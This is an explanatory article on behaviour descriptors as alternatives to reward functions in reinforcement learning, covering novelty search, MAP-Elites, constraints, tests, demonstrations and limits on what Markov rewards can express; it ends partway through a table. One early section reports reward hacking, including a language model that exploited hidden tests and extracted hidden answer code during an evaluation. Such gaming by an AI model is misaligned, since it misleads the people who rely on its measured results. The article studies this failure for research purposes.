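# Behaviour descriptors in place of reward functions in reinforcement learning, and the problem of learning them

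## What is a behaviour descriptor, and what is it meant to replace?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Someone has to write that reward, and training pushes the agent towards whatever earns it. A behaviour descriptor is a function that summarises what the agent did in a short list of numbers, such as where a robot ended up, how high it jumped, or how much of the time its left foot touched the ground. Researchers use these numbers to search for new kinds of behaviour, to sort the behaviours they have found, and sometimes to specify a particular behaviour for an agent to produce without writing a reward for it.

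Behaviour descriptors come from evolutionary computation, where candidate programs improve through copying, random variation and selection. An expert usually picks the numbers that make up a descriptor by hand, for one task. Several research groups have tried to learn these numbers from data, but it remains unclear whether any group has found the right ones, or what would make them right.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

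At each step the agent observes the state of its world, such as a robot's position and joint angles, and takes an action. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The world then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. This per-step reward (or Markov reward) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so earlier states and actions don't affect it.

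A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In *BXRL*, a paper on explaining what trained agents do, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) write the training objective as J(π), the average return of the policy π.

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with the same discounting. Suppose a robot starts in the left of two rooms, and at each step it can either stay where it is or move to the other room. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The policy "settle" moves to the right room on the first step and stays there. The policy "shuttle" moves at every step. The reward is 1 for each step that begins in the right room, minus 0.5 for each move.

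| State and action | Reward | Occupancy, "settle" | Occupancy, "shuttle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move | −0.5 | 1 | 5.26 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, move | 0.5 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Return | | 8.5 | −0.26 |

"Settle" is in the left room once, at step 0, and in the right room at every later step, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in all. Each column of occupancies adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), so dividing by 10 turns the entries into shares of discounted time. The return is each occupancy times its reward, summed down the column. It depends on nothing else about the trajectory, so the same occupancies give the return under any other per-step reward without running the robot again. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) relies on this property of a closely related quantity, the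 successor measure, which counts discounted future visits from a given starting state and action.

The occupancy measure describes behaviour completely enough to determine the expected return under any per-step reward. But it needs an entry for every state-action pair, and a robot with a dozen joints has far too many for anyone to read. A descriptor is much more compressed, so it loses information.

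### Why rewards are hard to write

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes his attempt to make them travel over land. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or a snake-like crawl. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some of them somersaulted, which kept the speed up a little longer. To prevent this, Sims had to let each body settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in its initial stance was gone.

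Fixes of this kind do not always work. Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced a static tower. He changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some scores then rose nearly tenfold, but the creatures that earned them did not jump. They were long poles with a few large blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

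Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, classes such cases as reward hacking, where optimisation finds an unexpected way to maximise the score without achieving the objective behind it. In an example he takes from earlier work on AI accidents, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans may do best by making new messes to clean. He distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the robot does reach its goal but breaks a vase on the way because the score doesn't include vases. Switching to a different proxy for cleanliness may not solve the problem. A robot rewarded for the dirt it picks up might knock over a plant to get at more dirt, and one scored by a person glancing at the room might hide the mess under a rug.

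Language models now show the same problem as the simulated creatures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave software tasks to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that in one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time at about 11.3 hours if such runs count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

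Lehman's explanation is that people bring much background knowledge to a request, such as which objects are fragile and what an acceptable solution looks like, and nobody knows how to write all of it into a function. In practice, experimenters write the obvious scoring function, see it go wrong in a way that makes sense only in hindsight, patch it and try again. Few of these failures are published because they happen before the final experiment begins, so the literature may well understate how common they are. In simulation they mostly waste time, but the consequences could be much worse for a robot that learns in an office full of people.

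A reward function without loopholes can still produce the wrong behaviour if its terms are badly weighted. Rachum and colleagues trained a simulated car on a reward of −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. The car first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane. From about 4 million steps onward, it learned to drive faster and collided more often, because the collision penalty was too small to offset the extra reward for speed.

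The step-by-step form of the reward does not explain all of this. Sims and Krcah used no per-step reward. Evolutionary search normally gives each run a single score, its fitness, and their creatures exploited that score just as thoroughly, so evaluating the run as a whole does not solve the problem. A descriptor also differs from a fitness because its values are not ranked from worse to better.

### From behaviour to a list of numbers

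Formally, a descriptor is a function *b* that takes a behaviour and returns a vector of *k* real numbers. The behaviour space is the set of vectors *b* can return, together with a distance between them.

The older example, from *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), is a robot in a maze described only by the place where it finishes, so that *b* = (*x*, *y*). A robot that walks straight to (3, 4) and one that wanders for a minute before stopping there have the same descriptor, so the distance between them is zero. A robot that stops at (3, 0) is 4 units away from both, however similar its route. Each point on the floor is the descriptor of infinitely many different neural networks.

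The other example is a two-legged walking robot, with a descriptor that gives the share of time each foot spends on the ground. A robot that hops along on its left foot might have the descriptor (0.6, 0). An idealised walk in which the feet strictly alternate, the same walk performed backwards, and jumping with both feet together while spending half the time in the air all give (0.5, 0.5). If those differences matter to the user, this descriptor is the wrong one, or at least has too few numbers.

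Papers disagree about what *b* takes as input. Bendib and colleagues define the descriptor as a map from states to behaviour space, β: S → B, and give the foot-contact pattern of a walking robot as an example. At a single instant, that pattern is a pair such as (1, 0), meaning left foot down and right foot up. But their method runs each candidate policy for 500 or 1,000 steps and assigns the whole policy one descriptor, so the states it visits have to be reduced to one point. Averaging the pattern over the run gives the share of time each foot is on the ground, and keeping only the last state gives a final position.

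A trajectory descriptor, *b*(τ), includes that step and takes the whole run as its input. The maze robot's final position is an example. If the policy or the environment is random, the same policy can produce different descriptor values in different runs.

One can describe the policy itself by averaging a trajectory descriptor over many runs, but the average may mislead. If the robot stops in the west corner of the maze in half the runs and in the east corner in the other half, its average final position is in the middle, where it never stops.

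Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour at the level of the policy. Their behaviour measure is any function *m*: Π → ℝ that assigns each policy a real number, with a larger value meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. A descriptor with *k* numbers amounts to *k* such measures. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who treated behaviours as dispositions, and require that a behaviour consist of actions, recur across runs, come in degrees and apply only within some limited scope. A single run may be too little to reveal a behaviour. In one of their examples, a music recommender with millions of songs answers 10% of queries with *The Final Countdown*. The fault exists only in the aggregate, because each play is unremarkable by itself.

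Their measure of tailgating, for example, is the average probability that the policy does not slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another vehicle. A policy that slows down with probability 0.9 in every such situation scores 0.1.

The definition is broader than the measures that Rachum and colleagues go on to recommend. "Any function" of the policy would include a robot's average final position in a given maze. The recommended measures use only the policy's action probabilities on a fixed list of observations, so one can compute them without running the policy and differentiate them with respect to its parameters. However, they leave out the consequences of actions. Where a maze robot stops depends on the walls as well as on its choices, and these measures don't take the walls into account. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge further difficulties.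 A measure of overtaking that checks whether the car pulls out 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead will give a misleadingly low value to a policy that pulls out at 10. The fixed list may also contain situations that a given policy never enters, where its action probabilities may be nonsense that training never corrected. For specifying behaviour, a trajectory descriptor averaged over runs is therefore often more natural, though it requires running the policy.

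### From exploring to specifying

Descriptors in this sense go back to Lehman and Stanley, who wanted to avoid deception, where following the objective's gradient leads away from the solution. They proposed novelty search, which ignores the objective and favours behaviour unlike any seen before. The descriptor keeps this search manageable by limiting what counts as new. In a maze, for example, there are endlessly many possible controllers, but if the descriptor records only where each one stops, there are far fewer behaviours to find. Lehman and Stanley did not claim to have removed the need for an expert. They wrote that the measure of novelty must suit the domain, just as a fitness function must, and that changing the descriptor changes how the search proceeds.

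In that first use, the descriptor was a means of exploring, and it was no longer needed once a robot had solved the maze. In quality-diversity search, the goal is a whole collection, containing the best example found of each kind of behaviour that the descriptor distinguishes. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) explains that each evaluation returns a descriptor, which typically captures how a solution solves the problem, and a fitness, which captures how well. The paper's motivation is similar to the complaint about rewards. Many engineering problems do not fit a simple cost function, so engineers keep adding and tuning terms, and even then they rarely build the resulting optimum. Quality-diversity search gives them an archive of perhaps a few thousand good solutions that differ in the chosen features, and they choose from it using knowledge they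 never had to write down. In one application, a six-legged robot acquires gaits that take it to any nearby point. The archive keeps a gait that veers right, though it is useless for going forward, because the robot can use it to go right.

This moves part of the human judgement from before the search to after it. The user of an archive can also make a choice that nobody foresaw. Bendib and colleagues give the example of a robot that damages a leg, after which someone selects a stored policy that avoids using it. They also describe recent methods that train a policy conditioned on a descriptor, so that a user can specify a behaviour as a point in behaviour space and the policy will attempt it. Rachum and colleagues build on the same ideas, but would train with the reward alone and use behaviour measures only to identify which pattern needs explaining.

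In all of these uses, the descriptor specifies which differences in behaviour count, but not which behaviour is wanted. The maze robot's descriptor is its final position wherever the goal is, and even if there is no goal. Choosing a behaviour requires something else, which may be a preference for places no robot has reached, a fitness function that ranks robots that stop at the same place, a target point, or a person browsing the archive.

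A descriptor is easiest to confuse with an objective when it is a single number. Sims's average ground velocity, for example, describes a creature adequately. It became an objective when he bred from the creatures with larger values, and only then did tall bodies that fall over become a problem. As Rachum and colleagues point out, the training objective J is itself a measure over policies, so a descriptor and an objective differ in how they are used, not in their mathematics.

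The choice of which differences to include in the descriptor still matters. Suppose the cleaning robot's descriptor is the amount of dirt left on the floor at the end of the day. A robot that only cleans and a robot that makes messes and then cleans them up have the same descriptor value, so no preference over those values can rank one above the other. Adding the number of messes made as a second coordinate distinguishes them, but the user must still specify that fewer messes are better.

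## How can a descriptor tell an agent what to do?

A descriptor doesn't rank behaviours, so the designer has to add a rule that turns its values into a training signal or a choice. Researchers have used at least five such rules. Some require the designer to specify which behaviour would be good, while others can be used without knowing this in advance.

### Seeking novelty

Novelty search keeps an archive of the descriptors of earlier behaviours and scores a new behaviour by its distance from them. In the most common formula, according to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the score is the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

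ρ(*b*) = (1/*k*) · [dist(*b*, μ₁) + … + dist(*b*, μ*ₖ*)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of *b*, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Suppose the archive holds three maze robots that stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at (1, 1) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (4, 3) is 4.24 units from (1, 0) and 4.47 from (0, 1), so it scores about 4.36, and the search selects it for breeding over the robot at (1, 1). The formula does not include the position of the exit, so the robot at (4, 3) gets the higher score even if the exit is at (1, 2), which is closer to the robot at (1, 1).

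Repeating a behaviour lowers its score. Once (4, 3) is in the archive, the next robot to stop there has neighbours at distances 0 and 4.24, so it scores 2.12. With two copies in the archive, a third would score zero.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that searching for novel behaviours can solve a task because there are only so many simple ways to behave, so the search must eventually move on to more complex ones. A deceptive objective also can't mislead the search, because the search doesn't use the objective. They compare a deceptive task to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart doesn't work and escaping requires first pushing them together.

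*Quality Diversity* (2016) adds that much depends on whether the descriptor is aligned with quality, meaning that finding new behaviours tends to lead to better ones. A maze robot's final position is well aligned, since an agent that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The number of left turns would be a much worse choice. The designer therefore has some influence over where the search goes, but only through the choice of descriptor, and cannot specify in advance what is good or bad.

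The designer must also supply the distance, the value of *k* and a rule for what enters the archive. If the aim is to solve a task, the search also needs a way to recognise a solution. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a version of novelty search that stops when an individual performs well enough on the objective. The objective does not affect what the search tries next.

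### Filling an archive and choosing from it

Quality-diversity search reintroduces a measure of performance, but compares only behaviours that resemble each other. Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, does this with a grid. The user chooses a performance measure, a descriptor with a few dimensions, and how many bins to divide each dimension into. For a two-legged robot, the measure might be speed and the descriptor the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Ten bins per foot give a grid of 100 cells. The algorithm then runs as follows.

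1. Generate some random controllers, run each one, and record its speed and its descriptor.
2. Put each controller in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two belong in the same cell, keep the faster.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its controller, and alter the copy at random.
4. Run the altered copy and record its speed and descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty or holds a slower controller, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
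6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the whole grid.

Suppose step 3 picks a walker with descriptor (0.5, 0.5) and a speed of 0.8 metres per second, and the altered copy hops on its left foot, with descriptor (0.62, 0.03) and a speed of 0.3 metres per second. An ordinary search for speed would discard the hopper. MAP-Elites keeps it if the cell for its descriptor is empty, and later altered copies of it may hop faster or fill other cells.

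Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write the goal as a family of constrained problems. For every point *b* in behaviour space, the task is to find the controller parameters θ that maximise the fitness *f*(θ), subject to the controller's descriptor being equal to *b*. Solving these problems one at a time would be wasteful, because a controller's descriptor is unknown until the controller has run. A search only for controllers that hop on the left foot would discard every controller that did something else, even the best walker found so far.

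Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons why some cells stay empty. The behaviour may not exist, as with a robot whose feet never touch the ground, or the search may have failed to find it. The user cannot tell from an empty cell which reason applies.

A grid also becomes impractical as the descriptor gains dimensions, since ten bins in each of twelve dimensions would make a trillion cells. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe an alternative, an unstructured collection. A new solution enters if it is further than a set threshold from every stored solution, or if it is better than its closest neighbour. The user has to choose the threshold, which determines how different two behaviours must be to count as distinct.

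Quality-diversity methods treat all parts of behaviour space as equally important during the search. They use the fitness function to select which hopper to keep in the archive, but they don't rank hopping above walking. The user chooses between behaviours after the search.

### Demanding a target value

A designer who already knows which descriptor value is wanted can ask for it. If *z* is the wanted value and *b*(τ) is the descriptor of one run τ, the training objective is to minimise the average distance between them:

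minimise over π: E[ ‖*b*(τ) − *z*‖ ]

Suppose the designer wants a bouncy gait with each foot on the ground 30% of the time, so the target is *z* = (0.3, 0.3). The alternating walk at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.28 away from the target, and a left-footed hop at (0.6, 0) is 0.42 away. Training to reduce this distance therefore favours the walk over the hop, and a bouncier walk over both.

The formula averages the distances rather than the descriptors because an average descriptor can hide what happens in individual runs. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5) and a policy stands only on its left foot in half of its runs and only on its right foot in the other half. Its average descriptor would match the target, even though every run would be about 0.71 away from it.

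In *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Popović pose this kind of target problem for animated characters. They look for the controller whose accumulated features are closest to a given vector, which they take from example motions. They also show that it would be hard to reach such a target by tuning reward weights by hand. In their example with two features, the weights can be described by an angle, and only angles between 222.5° and 229.2° produce a controller that is close enough. That range is less than 2% of the circle, and they expect the share to fall drastically as the number of features grows.

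A designer who wants many behaviours can train one policy for all of them. The policy takes the target descriptor *z* as an extra input, giving action probabilities π(*a* | *s*, *z*). Each training run uses a randomly drawn *z*, and the update makes actions more likely if they brought the run's descriptor closer to *z*. After training, the user enters a target and the policy tries to produce it, as in the methods that Bendib and colleagues describe. An archive stores a separate controller in each cell, whereas a single network can use what it learned about one target for others nearby. It also accepts a *z* that wasn't used in training, though the objective doesn't guarantee that the resulting descriptor will be close to it.

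The designer still has to choose the range of targets used in training and the scale of each coordinate. If one coordinate is a share between 0 and 1 and another is a speed in centimetres per second, the speed will dominate the distance. Rescaling the coordinates weights them, so some of the difficulty of weighting reward terms returns. The target also does not constrain anything the descriptor omits, such as direction or speed. If the descriptor omits speed but speed matters, the designer can maximise it subject to *b* = *z*, which is the problem MAP-Elites addresses in a single cell.

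### Setting limits

Often the designer doesn't want an exact value, only to keep some behaviour rare. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted video-game characters that reach a goal and behave acceptably on the way. They use constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its return subject to upper limits on other quantities:

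maximise *J*ᴿ(π) subject to *J*ₖ(π) ≤ *d*ₖ for *k* = 1, …, *K*

*J*ᴿ is the average return, *J*ₖ is the average total of a cost *C*ₖ, and *d*ₖ is its limit. Limits on arbitrary costs are hard to guess, so earlier researchers sometimes trained an unconstrained agent first to find out what values were normal. Roy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only costs that equal 1 at a step where a given event occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of such a cost is the share of time the event occurs, so the designer can require that a character stand in lava at most 1% of the time. A list of these shares is a descriptor of the same kind as the foot-contact shares, and the limits define a box in behaviour space.

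The algorithm trains the agent on the reward *R* − λ₁*C*₁ − … − λ*ᴋ*C*ᴋ*, where each multiplier λₖ is a penalty weight set by the algorithm rather than the designer. If the character looks away from a marker 25% of the time and the limit is 10%, the algorithm raises the corresponding multiplier at a rate that depends on the excess, 0.15. If the share later falls to 5%, the multiplier shrinks and the other terms count for more again.

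Roy and colleagues first tested how well fixed weights chosen by hand would work. They tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination. When the only requirement was to look at the marker 90% of the time, all seven agents met it and many also navigated well. When they added a requirement to avoid lava, only 2 of 49 agents met both and performed well. When they added a third, about not running out of energy, none of 343 did. They acknowledge that a better search method than a grid would waste fewer runs. A finer grid might have found good weights that this one missed, but the 343 runs already took about a billion steps of experience.

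Roy and colleagues then tested their own method with five limits in a small arena. The character could be off the ground for at most 40% of the time and look away from the marker for at most 10%. Standing in lava, exceeding a speed limit and running low on energy each had a limit of 1%. The method worked with each limit separately. When they imposed all five together, the agent learned to satisfy them but failed completely at reaching the goal. A character that stays on safe ground, faces the marker and recharges when necessary would break none of the rules, even if it never reached the goal.

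They fixed this by making success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the limits and completed the task. It learned much faster when the algorithm also used the success constraint's multiplier as the weight on the main reward whenever that multiplier was larger than the reward's usual weight. The main reward gives a little credit for each bit of progress, while the success constraint measures only whether the agent reaches the goal.

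A multiplier can grow so large that learning collapses. This happened in another test, where the agent was given an impossible demand, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps before a feasible one replaced it. The multiplier kept growing because the agent could not meet the demand. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward sum to 1 prevented the collapse. With these additions, the method also worked in a much larger world with buildings, uneven terrain and 50 jump-pads, under four limits and a success requirement of 80%, though training took up to 50 million steps.

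These limits apply to averages over many steps. Over 100 episodes of equal length, a character can avoid lava in 99, spend all of the other one in it, and still meet a 1% limit. A designer who wants to prevent this would need a condition on each episode.

### Setting tests

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) puts the conditions on single runs. A pass-fail test maps a whole trajectory to 1 or 0, and an indicative test maps it to a real number, such as average speed. With *m* pass-fail tests, the goal is a policy for which the expected number of passes is *m*, so that essentially every run passes every test. This goal doesn't require a maximum. Yu and colleagues compare it to driving, where people want to arrive within a certain time, safely and in reasonable comfort, and don't try to minimise the time regardless of everything else.

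In a running task for a simulated two-legged walker, the cosine of the torso's tilt must be at least 0.9, the torso must be higher than 1.2, and the forward speed must reach 8. The indicative tests supply the descriptor's coordinates, and the pass-fail tests define the acceptable region.

A verdict of pass or fail gives an untrained agent very little to learn from, since early runs fail nearly everything. The algorithm therefore compares pairs of trajectories and estimates which is closer to passing all the tests. It goes through a fixed order of checks:

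- If both trajectories pass everything, they tie.
- Otherwise the one that passes more tests wins.
- If the counts are equal, the algorithm looks at the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and prefers the trajectory that passes where the other fails.
- If that doesn't separate them, it compares the indicative results, starting with the quantity that training has improved least.

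Suppose one run is upright and tall but slow, and another is upright and fast but crouched. Each passes two tests. If 5% of past runs passed the speed test and 40% passed the height test, the fast run ranks higher because fewer past runs passed the speed test.

A neural network then learns to give each trajectory a return that agrees with these comparisons, using only the indicative results as input. A second network learns a per-step reward whose sum over a trajectory matches that return, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on this reward. The method still uses a reward, but the designer doesn't write it. Yu and colleagues found that learning the per-step reward directly from the comparisons made training unstable.

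They prove that an idealised policy update moves the policy no further from the set of policies that pass, provided the return never ranks a trajectory below one that is further from the set of fully passing trajectories. They don't prove that their order of checks measures this distance correctly, and they call the order a heuristic. For example, a run that passes two tests and badly fails the third may well be further from success than one that narrowly fails two.

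In experiments on simulated robots, the method matched or beat the same learning algorithm trained on the benchmark's own reward, after a slower start. In the clearest example, a running walker, the benchmark's reward gives standing height three times the weight of uprightness, but the agent trained on it stayed upright without keeping its torso high enough. The test-trained agent did both at a similar speed, although it moved less steadily. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, the results were comparable on several tasks and clearly worse on others.

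Yu and colleagues built their tests only from quantities that already appeared in the benchmark's reward. Their experiments therefore show that tests can replace the weighting of known quantities. They did not try to find the right quantities for a new task.

### Matching demonstrations

Sometimes a person can perform the wanted behaviour without being able to give numbers for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. They could both drive competently, but doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well. They assume that a good driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, *R*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of these features over a run:

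μ(π) = E[ φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + … ]

The policy's average return is then *w* · μ(π). In the two-room example from the previous section, suppose the features are "in the right room" and "moving", which depend on the action as well as the state, as the method allows. The policy "settle" has μ = (9, 1), and "shuttle" has μ = (4.74, 10). With weights of 1 and −0.5, these give the returns in the earlier table, 8.5 and −0.26. A learner given only demonstrations of "settle" can estimate (9, 1) without knowing the weights, and any policy that matches those two numbers will also have an average return of 8.5.

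If the learner's feature expectations only approximately match the expert's, to within a distance ε, its return is still within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't have to find out the expert's weights.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, computes that policy's feature expectations, and searches for weights again with the new policy included. Arbital's post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every earlier attempt, with each new policy trained to be classified as the expert.

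Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator with 15 features, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. In one style, the demonstrator kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, spending 71% of the time in that lane and 29% off the road to its right. The learned policy spent 74% and 26% of the time there, respectively. In another, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the learned policy. The match was looser for time in the middle lane, which was 47% for the demonstrator and 32% for the policy.

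No true reward existed in this experiment, so Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by the features and by watching the cars. They used far less data than their theory calls for. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for an error of 1 in the return at 95% confidence.

The algorithm's guarantee applies to the list of policies it returns. Either a person inspects the policies and picks one, as happened with the cars, or the agent picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average features match. Lee and Popović point out that the random version is useless for animation, because choosing randomly between standing still and running does not produce walking. Their modified algorithm searches for the single policy closest to the demonstration. In a game where a character dodges bombs, they report that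 the original algorithm's policy was about eight times as far off as theirs.

Both methods rely on features that a person supplied. Lee and Popović say that if a key feature is missing, no method of this type will learn the style meaningfully. They watched the learned character, noticed how it differed from the example, and added a feature for the difference, such as the orientation of the torso. They needed only a few rounds of this, but it resembles how engineers patch a reward.

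### Who states the wanted behaviour, and when

If someone moved the exit of the maze to another corner, novelty search would score every robot as before, and only the test that ends the search would change. An archive of the most energy-efficient robot for each final position would also stay the same, but the user would pick from a different cell. A designer who had set a target position, a limit on how often the robot may fail to reach the exit, or a test for reaching it would have to write a new one, and a demonstrator would have to drive the new route. Of these approaches, only targets, limits or tests, and demonstrations specify the wanted behaviour directly.

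| Use of the descriptor | Who says what is wanted | When | Is a reward or fitness still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek novelty | Nobody; the designer says only which differences count | Never, apart from a test that recognises success | Not to guide the search |
| Fill an archive | The user, by choosing from it | After the search | Yes, a fitness to rank similar behaviours |
| Demand a target | The designer or user, as a value *z* | Before training, or at each use if the policy takes *z* as an input | Only to choose among behaviours that reach *z* |
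| Set limits | The designer, as maximum frequencies | Before training | Yes, for the main task |
| Set tests | The designer, as pass marks | Before training | Not a hand-written one; the algorithm learns one |
| Match demonstrations | The demonstrator, by example | Before training | Not a hand-written one; the algorithm builds one from the features |

The last column shows what a person has to write. The methods of Roy, Yu, and Abbeel and Ng all train the policy on a per-step reward at some stage, because the standard reinforcement learning algorithms they use require one. The designer still chooses the quantities that go into that reward, but the algorithm determines how to combine them.

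## Can a reward function say the same thing?

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can specify any task. The usual form of this assumption is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is true of per-step rewards, the only advantage a descriptor can have over a reward is convenience. Whether it is true depends on what the reward can take into account and on what counts as specifying a task.

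### Always going the same way

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis for per-step rewards. A task in the paper can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and a ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest possible return and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking if the returns are in the same order. The paper proves that for each kind of task, there are examples that no per-step reward can express.

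One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, where the state is the robot's position. The proof is short if there are only two directions. Suppose the robot moves one cell left or right at each step on a circular track, and some reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal.

1. "Always left" visits every cell. Since no policy earns more, moving left must be a best action in every cell.
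2. "Always right" also visits every cell, so moving right must be a best action in every cell too.
3. A policy that takes a best action at every step is optimal. Both actions are best everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including one that paces back and forth between two cells.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, where acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Reward functions can express some additional tasks under this requirement. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both. Giving the first action a higher reward in both states is enough. But the circular track still can't be expressed. If "always left" earns more than "always right", then "always right" isn't optimal, so there is a cell where switching its action to left would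 raise its return. The policy with that one switch earns more than "always right", but it is unacceptable because it mixes directions.

Tasks that no reward function can express also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

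The track task is easy to specify with a descriptor. The descriptor *p* is the share of steps in a run that go left, and the designer accepts only runs where *p* is 0 or 1. A robot that paces back and forth has *p* = 0.5 and fails. One that chooses its direction by a fair coin toss at every step would pass in only 2 of 1,024 ten-step runs on average. To train the robot, the designer can penalise each run by the distance from *p* to the nearer of 0 and 1.

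### Aiming for half

The difficulty doesn't require a track, or even more than one state. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, left and right, and the designer wants it to go left half the time. If left pays *a* and right pays *b*, an agent that goes left with probability *p* earns on average

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)

per step. This is a straight line in *p*. If *a* is larger, the best choice is *p* = 1, and if *b* is larger, it is *p* = 0. If they are equal, every value of *p* is optimal. No choice of *a* and *b* makes 0.5 the only optimum. The score −(*p* − 0.5)² does, since it is zero at 0.5 and negative everywhere else.

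An upper limit leads to the same problem. Suppose going left earns a reward of 1, going right earns nothing, and the agent may go left at most half the time. If the designer enforces the limit with a fixed penalty on each left step, the best policy is to always go left when the penalty is below 1 and always go right when it is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same. The constrained method of Roy and colleagues keeps changing the penalty during training, so its reward isn't fixed.

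The general version uses the occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of achievable occupancy measures as a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. The return under any reward is a linear function on this shape, so at least one corner always has the highest return. A point between corners can be optimal only if those corners are optimal too.

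Convex reinforcement learning allows objectives that are not linear in the occupancy measure. In *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024), the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure, meaning that the function's value at the average of two occupancy measures is never above the average of its values at the two. One such function is the divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and an expert's, and minimising it is a form of imitation. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) formulates the same problem as the minimisation of a convex function over the polytope of occupancy measures.

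Reward-based training can still solve these problems if the reward keeps changing. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which applies related ideas to finding diverse policies, describes an algorithm that averages the occupancy measures of all policies so far, works out how the objective being minimised would change if each action became more frequent, and uses the negative of that change as the next policy's reward.

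With the penalty (*p* − 0.5)², the reward for going left is −2(*p̄* − 0.5), where *p̄* is the average share so far. If the first policy always goes left, *p̄* is 1 and the next policy loses 1 for each step to the left, so it always goes right. The average is then 0.5. When the penalty is convex, the average is guaranteed to converge to an optimum, but the individual policies aren't, so the designer could end up with several policies that each go only one way. The guarantee also doesn't cover the circular track, because a penalty that is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and positive in between isn't convex.

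### One run or the average of many

So far "half the time" could mean a policy's average over many runs or its share in each run. Take runs of ten steps and four ways of choosing a direction:

| Policy | Average share to the left | Squared error of the average | Average squared error per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
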